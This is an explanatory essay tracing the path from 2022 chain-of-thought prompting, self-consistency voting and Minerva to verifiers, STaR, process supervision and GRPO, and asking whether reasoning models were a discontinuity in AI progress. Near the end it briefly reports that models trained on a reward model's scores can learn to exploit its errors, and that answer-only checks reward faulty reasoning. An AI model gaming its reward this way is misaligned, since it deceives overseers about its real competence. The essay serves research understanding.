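# From chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: was it a sudden jump in AI progress?

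## What is the question, and what would count as a sudden jump?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that existing models, without any further training, solved far more problems when prompted to write out these steps. Starting in 2024, developers released models trained to write such steps, first OpenAI's o1 and then R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are called reasoning models, and they are now the standard kind.

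If rewording a request already produced the gain in 2022, later training may only have made it permanent, and a chart of AI progress should continue smoothly through 2024. If training added much more than rewording had, or if testers had mostly left the earlier gain out of their scores, the chart should show a break. People who argue about how abruptly AI will advance want to know which happened, but they don't all define a break the same way.

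### How a model is made, and how people get more out of it

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters, or about three-quarters of a word, per token of English text. A model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that writes out its working first can therefore use that working when it produces the answer.

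What the model writes depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Developers set the weights in stages, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has not been trained to follow instructions or work through problems.

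Post-training is any further training after that. One form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on more examples of the kind of output the developers want. In another form, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, so that outputs like the good ones become more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. When it comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

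The text people give a trained model is called the prompt. Producing a reply is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. Longer chains of thought take more inference compute. OpenAI charges customers for the tokens a reasoning model uses internally, although they do not appear in the answer.

Bengio and colleagues show the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning step answers "a sugar cube" and then fits each line of the riddle to that answer, even claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model works through the lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean because of the reference to morning. The examples are adapted from real responses, and one riddle doesn't show how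 often the extra steps help. It does show that the extra inference compute goes into considering candidates that the model can drop before it answers.

Elicitation means getting better performance out of a model without changing its weights. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several methods, such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools like a Python interpreter, and sampling many answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Chain of thought began as an elicitation technique, in the prompt, and later became part of post-training, which changed the weights.

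That crossing makes progress harder to measure. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it was tested. If testers ask an older model for a bare answer and let a newer one reason at length, part of the difference in scores comes from elicitation that the older model didn't receive. Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers sometimes train models on questions that testers later use, and that good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

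### Why smoothness matters in the takeoff debate

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and researchers have argued for years over whether it will be gradual or abrupt (Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known opponents). If progress is smooth, today's trends are a guide to tomorrow's systems, and safety methods that work on weaker models have some chance of working on slightly stronger ones. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* describes the opposite case, a "Discrete World" where trends and safety techniques usually fail to carry over from weak systems to strong ones. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, says that a large discontinuity would arguably make advanced AI more likely to arrive earlier than predicted and to shift power on a large scale. The group's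 *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that a takeover of the world could happen without any step change, but is less likely that way. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has seen justifies putting the chance of a large discontinuity above the very low base rate for technology in general, though it calls the question open. The arrival of reasoning models was not itself takeoff, but it is a recent example of a new method against which both sides can check their expectations.

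### Level jumps, slope changes and new kinds of method

People use "discontinuity" for at least three different things, and a single episode can be one of them without being the others.

A level jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend. Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by ten points a year, and a new technique adds twenty points at once. If the score then keeps rising by ten points a year, the field remains two years ahead of the old trend.

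A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose instead that the technique adds nothing on its first day but doubles the pace to twenty points a year. The field is then one year ahead of the old schedule after one year, and five years ahead after five. At the two-year mark, the score is forty points above the start, the same as under the level jump. Someone who looked only at that date couldn't tell which change had happened, even though the two lead to forecasts that soon diverge.

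Land speed records show a change in slope with hardly any jump. According to AI Impacts, their pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year at about the time jet-propelled vehicles arrived, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend across the whole series. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, discovered in 1987, brought both a jump and a change in slope. It put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. For reasoning models, one of the curves that Epoch AI tried in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed "both a level shift and a slope change".

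In its third use, the word means that a new technique looks different in kind from what came before. We can infer very little about measured progress from that. AlexNet, a neural network entered in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, made deep learning the dominant approach in the field. Yet AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of contest results, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship remarkable mainly for its size, was roughly 400 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons were both new in kind and some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. Training a model to reason may therefore well deserve to be called a new paradigm even if it produced no jump in the scores.

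Part of the disagreement is about definitions, so two people can accept every point on a chart and still disagree about whether it contains a discontinuity. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous if there is a step in either capability or its rate of change. It calls growth "continuous, but fast" if it follows one steep curve throughout, such as a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. By these definitions, acceleration alone does not show a discontinuity, because a hyperbola accelerates constantly without switching from one regime to another.

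### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggested examples of abrupt technological change and looked for historical data on them to estimate a base rate for abrupt progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to calculate suddenness as a number of years.

The researchers begin by fixing the earlier rate of progress. For each new data point they decide which stretch of history forms the current trend and whether it looks linear or exponential. They then take the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch, leaving the new point out, and do not fit a line through all the data. Next they ask how many years the old rate would have needed to produce the advance. Finally they subtract the years that actually passed. For a linear trend the whole calculation is

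$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

where $y$ is the value of the metric, $t$ the date, $r$ the earlier yearly rate and $D$ the size of the discontinuity in years. In AI Impacts' own example a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, and it arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends the same reasoning applies to the logarithm of the metric: if something has been doubling every year and then grows eightfold in a single year, three years of progress have arrived in one, and the discontinuity is two years.

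If a metric doesn't change for a century and then jumps to exactly where the old trend would have put it, the subtraction gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and uses "substantial" for both. A data point can count as a discontinuity only if at least two points come before it, because otherwise there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The group treats a metric's first rise from zero separately. Every metric that starts at zero must rise from it once, so that rise is little evidence about jumps in an existing trend. Many AI benchmarks start with scores near zero, so at first the method has little earlier progress to use as a baseline.

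The researchers also have a rule for deciding when to start a new trend. They keep measuring against the old trend after one discontinuity, but after two in a row they generally accept that a faster mode of growth has begun and start a new trend at the third point. A lasting increase in the rate of progress can therefore count as one or two discontinuities and then no longer be counted, because the new trend already predicts fast progress.

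When earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can land far from the best-guess trend line without being very surprising. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities it found in 38 trends, only 20 were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical frequency, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

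The choice of trend matters as much as the data. The *Great Eastern* is 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier warships better.

The ten-year threshold is also very demanding in a field as fast-moving as AI. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 100,000. A single advance would have to deliver all of that growth ahead of schedule to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A model that put the field two years ahead would fall far below the threshold but could still matter a great deal to anyone planning for the next two years. For AI, the size of a jump in years is therefore more informative than whether it qualifies as a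 discontinuity.

AI Impacts also records the best result it is confident of at each date, not the best that might have been possible. This matters for chain of thought because, with language models, the convention would leave out any ability that nobody had yet drawn out with the right prompt. If researchers later retest older models with better prompts, the early part of the curve rises and any later jump shrinks.

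## What did chain-of-thought prompting achieve in 2022?

Researchers at Google asked a large language model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys six more. The model answered 27. When the researchers changed the example that came before the question, the model gave the correct answer of 9, with no change to its weights.

In both versions the prompt opened with a solved problem about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. One version gave only the answer, 11, while the other also showed the working: five balls to start with, six more from the cans, and 5 + 6 = 11. After seeing the working, the model solved the next problem in the same way, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before giving its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named this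 method chain-of-thought prompting. It is a form of few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples into the prompt (a zero-shot prompt has none). For their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight examples by hand and used them on almost every benchmark.

### Written working before 2022

The idea of making a model show its working was older than chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues trace it to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to solve word problems through steps in ordinary language. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues collected a larger set of worked solutions and used it to further train an existing model. That same year Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". The models predicted a Python program's output more accurately when they first wrote down what each line produced. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning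 in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye's group tried scratchpads both with further training and with examples in the prompt, mainly on programs.

Wei and colleagues showed that a handful of worked examples in the prompt was enough for a much wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, common-sense questions and puzzles with letters and coins. Almost anyone can write eight worked solutions, which takes much less work than writing a training set of them.

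Writing out steps had not always helped models. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested models on competition problems and found that they were less accurate when they wrote a solution before giving the answer. The best-scoring model had only 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters are mostly the weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The results of 2022 suggest that such models were too small to benefit.

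### What prompting gained on unchanged weights

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. Wei and colleagues tested each model on it twice, once with answer-only examples in the prompt and once with worked ones. These are some of their scores, as percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
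| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The small models did not improve, and most got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM sometimes made this mistake too. In one problem, someone cuts a four-foot wire into six-inch pieces. The model multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the largest PaLM first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for any benefit at roughly 100 billion parameters. Their figures suggest it was lower for some models, since chain-of-thought prompting tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score.

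Prompting for steps therefore made scores rise much more steeply with model size. If someone retested the models of earlier years with worked examples, the large ones would score higher, while the small ones would score the same or lower.

The gain also depended on the problem. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations, chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. On problems with a single operation, the same model scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 lost two points. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

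How large the advance looks depends on the starting point. Compared with answer-only prompting, PaLM gained 39 points on GSM8K. But the best earlier system, a GPT-3 with further training and a second model to check its answers, had already reached 55%, so PaLM raised the record by only two points. What had changed was mainly the cost of getting there, since PaLM needed no training on the task. (The paper first appeared in January 2022, but its current version compares scores with leaderboards from May, so not all of its results date from January.)

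The worked examples turned out to be largely unnecessary. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) put no examples in the prompt and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". After writing out its reasoning, the model gave its final answer in response to a second prompt containing the question and that reasoning. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the GSM8K score nearly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith the model went from solving 17.7% of the problems to solving 78.7%. Eight worked examples brought the same model to 48.7% on GSM8K, so one general sentence produced about four-fifths of the improvement. That sentence contains no mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any, and the result is some of the clearest evidence that the model already had the ability.

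Kojima and colleagues also show how easily a poor baseline can inflate a gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. When they ended the prompt with a plainer request for the answer, the score was 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, so the apparent gain had come from the wording of the baseline prompt. On GSM8K the same change made hardly any difference, so the gain there is real.

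The third technique of that year spent more inference compute. Models do not have to pick the likeliest token every time. They can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and then the same question produces different chains of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per problem, ignored the differences in reasoning and took the most common final answer:

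$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, $m$ is the number of chains, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one when the two answers match and zero otherwise. The method works because correct chains reach the same answer, while wrong chains tend to reach different ones. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it fails when the model reaches the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

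On GSM8K, the vote raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. A model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Together, chain-of-thought prompting and voting cut PaLM's failure rate from about 82% to 26% without changing its weights, but they required generating 40 long answers per question instead of one short one.

Chain-of-thought prompting drew out abilities that models already had, and those abilities depended on earlier training as well as on size. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Codex, both of which they describe as GPT-3 models with 175 billion parameters. Given the same worked examples, the older version solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems and the newer one solved 60.1%.

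### Why written steps help

The usual explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of work in sequence if it has to answer at once. These models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. The largest PaLM has 118 layers, so without writing out any intermediate steps, it must work out the first token of its answer within 118 successive layers, however hard the problem is. A longer question gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers.

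Written steps get round this limit. Each token the model produces joins the text and goes back in at the bottom of the stack when the model produces the next one. A result that took the whole stack to compute, such as 23 − 20 = 3, can then be the starting point of the next calculation. With 50 tokens of working, up to 50 × 118 = 5,900 layers can act one after another. This extra depth matters most when each step needs the result of the previous one. The model may not need it if the steps are independent or it has learned a shortcut.

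Wei and colleagues tested several rival explanations on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and on PaLM. One was that any extra tokens would help. To test it, they had the models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K with dots, 6.5% with no working and 14.3% with full steps. This fits fairly well with the explanation that written steps let the model compute in sequence, though it may at first seem to count against any explanation based on computation. A dot is the same whatever the model has just worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer, and a row of dots adds parallel computation but no depth.

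LaMDA scored only 6.1% when the examples in the prompt placed the steps after the answer, which suggests that the steps do more than bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Writing only an equation was not enough either, and gave 5.4%. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA had to write the equation directly, it took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, and also made an arithmetic error. It got 5 points for the second half and 9 in total when it described each half of the game in words.

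Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, apart from an arithmetic slip or a missing step. These experiments show that the content of the steps matters and that it has to come before the answer. None of them separates the effect of depth from the other benefits of working in small pieces, such as making each piece resemble text the model has seen before.

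### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

The record on grade-school problems was already 55%, which left limited room for surprise. There was much more room on the MATH benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues had published in March 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can check. As a rough comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

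The best language model solved 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend across model sizes and calculated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. That is more than $10^{23}$ times as many as PaLM has. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms.

On 30 June 2022 a system from Google called Minerva reached 50.3%. Its makers, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started with PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical notation, taking care to keep the formulas intact. The largest Minerva processed 26 billion tokens in this extra training. For the test, they put four problems with worked solutions into the prompt, had the model write 64 solutions to each new problem, and took the most common answer. Their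 published scores allow a rough division of the gain:

| System | Score on MATH | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | +1.9 |
| The same model after mathematical training (Minerva) | 33.6% | +24.8 |
| Minerva with a majority vote | 50.3% | +16.7 |

Further training accounts for 57% of the total rise and majority voting, which is elicitation, for 38%. The effect of written steps isn't shown separately because the comparison includes no answer-only run on MATH. The prompt consisted of worked solutions, so PaLM's 8.8% very likely includes any help from the steps, which was at most 8.8 points. The steps may well have contributed far more after the mathematical training, since both the 33.6% score and the vote used solutions that Minerva wrote out. The shares also depend on the order of the rows, since voting might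 have added only a few points to a model that solved 8.8% of the problems.

The same models showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K. Writing out steps raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to about 57%, while the extra mathematical training added only about two points. PaLM's original training had provided enough knowledge for grade-school problems, but the model needed a prompt to use it. It mostly lacked the knowledge for competition mathematics, so prompting could not achieve much there without further training. Size was less important than this training. The smallest Minerva, with about one-sixtieth of the largest PaLM's parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH with a single answer per problem.

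Lewkowycz and colleagues found no clear sign that Minerva was recalling problems from its training data, which was a concern because many of them are on the web. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved with high agreement between samples, searched for them in the mathematical web pages it had trained on, and found none. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy showed no clear drop. A smaller concern was that some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. This was true of about 8% of the correct answers they read, but 30% of those at the highest level of difficulty.

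The Minerva paper also reports pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva got 43.4% of problems right, but at least one of 256 samples had the right final answer for 84.5% of them. The paper estimates that this share was still above 68% after excluding answers that were right by luck. The model could therefore produce correct solutions to many problems on which the vote chose a wrong answer.

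### What forecasters had expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind, with prize money for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on MATH as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt thought this was optimistic.

Minerva came out on the day the first forecast fell due. It scored 50.3%, almost four times the expected score and far out in the tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. A day earlier, the best published score was 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Checking a forecast on a single date is therefore a crude test when scores rise in large, irregular steps.

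Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, made a separate forecast without that limit and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Besides mathematical reasoning, the contest's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where the result was about 68% against a forecast of 57.1%. They overestimated progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

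Elicitation explains only part of the surprise on MATH. Without the vote, Minerva would still have scored 33.6%, more than twice the forecast. But when Lewkowycz and colleagues gave their four worked examples to OpenAI's davinci-002, which had none of Google's extra training, it scored 19.1%. This was apparently the same model that Kojima and colleagues had been testing that spring. Anyone with access to it could probably have beaten the forecast weeks before Minerva, but the best published score was still 6.9%. Some of the jump on 30 June happened because researchers had been slow to find out what existing models could do.

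AI Impacts would not count the episode as a discontinuity, because MATH had almost no earlier trend to compare it with. Forecasts can be used in place of a trend, and Minerva was three years ahead of them. In June 2022 it reached roughly the score that forecasters had expected for June 2025.

Forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for the following year, and the record in June 2023, 69.6%, was slightly below his median. But the longer-range forecasts from 2021 remained far too low. Six months before Minerva, Barnett (2021) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. It resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%, about 40 points above what the Hypermind forecasters had expected for mid-2025.

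## How did a way of prompting become something to train for?

When majority voting selected a wrong answer from Minerva's samples, the right answer was often among them too. Researchers could try to get more answers right by training a second model to recognise correct solutions, or by training the original model to produce them more often. Both methods had been published before Minerva came out, and researchers had combined them by the end of 2022.

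### Verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the GSM8K benchmark and a new way to do well on it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model trained to write full solutions solved 20.6% of the test problems, against 5.2% for one trained to give only the answer. Training could therefore produce a benefit at that size that prompting for steps, tried a few months later, did not.

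However, results from fine-tuning alone improved slowly with model size. By a rough extrapolation, a model would have needed $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. So Cobbe and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these marked solutions to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. To answer a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

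With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. The verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The 175-billion-parameter model with a verifier reached 55%, which was still the best score when PaLM was tested in 2022.

Accuracy rose as the model sampled more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Cobbe and colleagues also found that with more passes through the training set, the solution-writing model's accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts dropped sharply because its solutions became too alike.

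The verifier learned from all the sampled solutions, right and wrong. The model that had written them learned nothing from them.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used the samples to train the model that wrote them. They began with a model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Their procedure runs as follows:

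1. With the worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a chain of thought (a "rationale") and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one reaches the right answer, they keep it too, but remove the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
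4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving.

Without hints, the model gets no training signal from the problems it fails, so the training loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. A hint gives the model the correct answer, and the model then only has to explain why it is correct. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as the answer. When the model was trained on addition, a single round with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, it generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

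Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning to give the answer directly. With STaR, it scored 72.5%, or 68.8% without hints. A GPT-3 model thirty times its size, fine-tuned to answer directly, had scored 73.0%. Each question has five options, so a random guess is right about one time in five, and some of the rationales the loop kept must have reached the right answer by luck.

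The result on GSM8K was much weaker. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 3.1% with a prompt to 10.7% with STaR, and hints contributed little to the improvement. The model found usable solutions to fewer than 30% of the training problems, so it could not learn from the rest. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. To raise the expected reward, training should change the weights in the direction

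$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the rationale and answer that the model produced. The gradient of $\log p$ is the direction that makes this rationale and answer more likely. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero whenever the answer is wrong, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of STaR's training set. In March 2022, two and a half years before o1, there was thus already a rough form of what people now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

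### The same loop on a larger model

That November, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tried the loop at DeepMind on a model with 70 billion parameters. They left out the hints and had the model make 96 attempts at each problem. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, and they trained reward models, their name for verifiers. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that the resulting models solved:

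| Training | One answer | Majority vote of 96 | Vote weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 45.7 | 58.6 | 72.2 |
| STaR loop without hints | 63.6 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | 58.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | 68.8 | 82.2 | 87.3 |

After the training loop, a single answer from the model was right more often than a vote over 96 answers had been before. Training had moved some of the benefit of sampling into the weights, so getting that benefit no longer required generating many answers to each question. Most of the difference from GPT-J's 10.7% came from the stronger starting model. A better base model solves more of the training problems, so it has more solutions to learn from.

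The loop also needed people to supply only the final answer to each question, which was one to four tokens long, while imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human writing per question. The two methods gave similar accuracy.

But reinforcement learning helped less when the system already sampled many answers. Added to imitation, it raised the accuracy of single answers by ten points and the accuracy of the weighted vote over many answers by less than two.

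### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer will still reward it. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the trained model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then gave the correct answer, 12.

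Outcome supervision trains a model on the final answer alone, while process supervision trains it on the correctness of each step. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found a mistake in the reasoning of 19.8% after the STaR loop and 11.4% after imitation. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The STaR figure would be 8% if both had to find a mistake and 32% if one was enough.

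More surprisingly, one reward model was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet its ratings of individual steps matched human annotators' 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. When they used such a reward model for reinforcement learning instead of a direct check of the answer, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, and accuracy rose. In 2022, then, the evidence favoured using a reward model over checking answers directly.

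In May 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a stronger case for judging steps. The OpenAI team, which included several of the people behind the 2021 verifiers, used GPT-4 and the harder MATH benchmark. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, they mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The finished reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution.

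GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The system solved 78.2% of the problems by choosing the highest-scoring solution to each. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. The advantage of judging steps grew with the number of solutions to choose from, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this advantage at about 8%.

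The comparison was not quite fair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions, and the large reward model replaced the human annotators. Step labels also gave better results there, at every amount of data tested. On about 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, accuracy was 72.9% with step labels and 63.8% with outcome labels.

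Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train GPT-4 itself, though they called reinforcement learning of this kind "a natural next step". They had already fine-tuned GPT-4 for one pass on its own solutions that reached the right answer, but only to make it write each step on a new line. This fine-tuning amounts to one round of STaR without hints.

Process supervision was an expensive way to train large models, and its labels were unreliable even with trained annotators. DeepSeek researchers cite an estimate that about a fifth of OpenAI's published step labels are wrong. A method called Math-Shepherd reduced the cost by removing the need for human step labels. As *LeanPRM* (2026) explains, it judges a step by having the model continue from that point several times and checking how often it reaches the right answer. A harder problem to solve is that a reward model is only an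 approximation. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained directly on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit its errors instead of reasoning better. Cobbe and colleagues had met a mild form of this problem when they sampled more than 400 solutions.

### GRPO

Reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing power. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each reward with the reward the model was expected to get, since a right answer to an easy problem provides little information. PPO estimates this expected reward with a second neural network, which is typically about as large as the model itself and has to be trained alongside it.

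Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did without the second network. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. The "advantage" of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

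where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep any single update small and stop the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, because a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are right.

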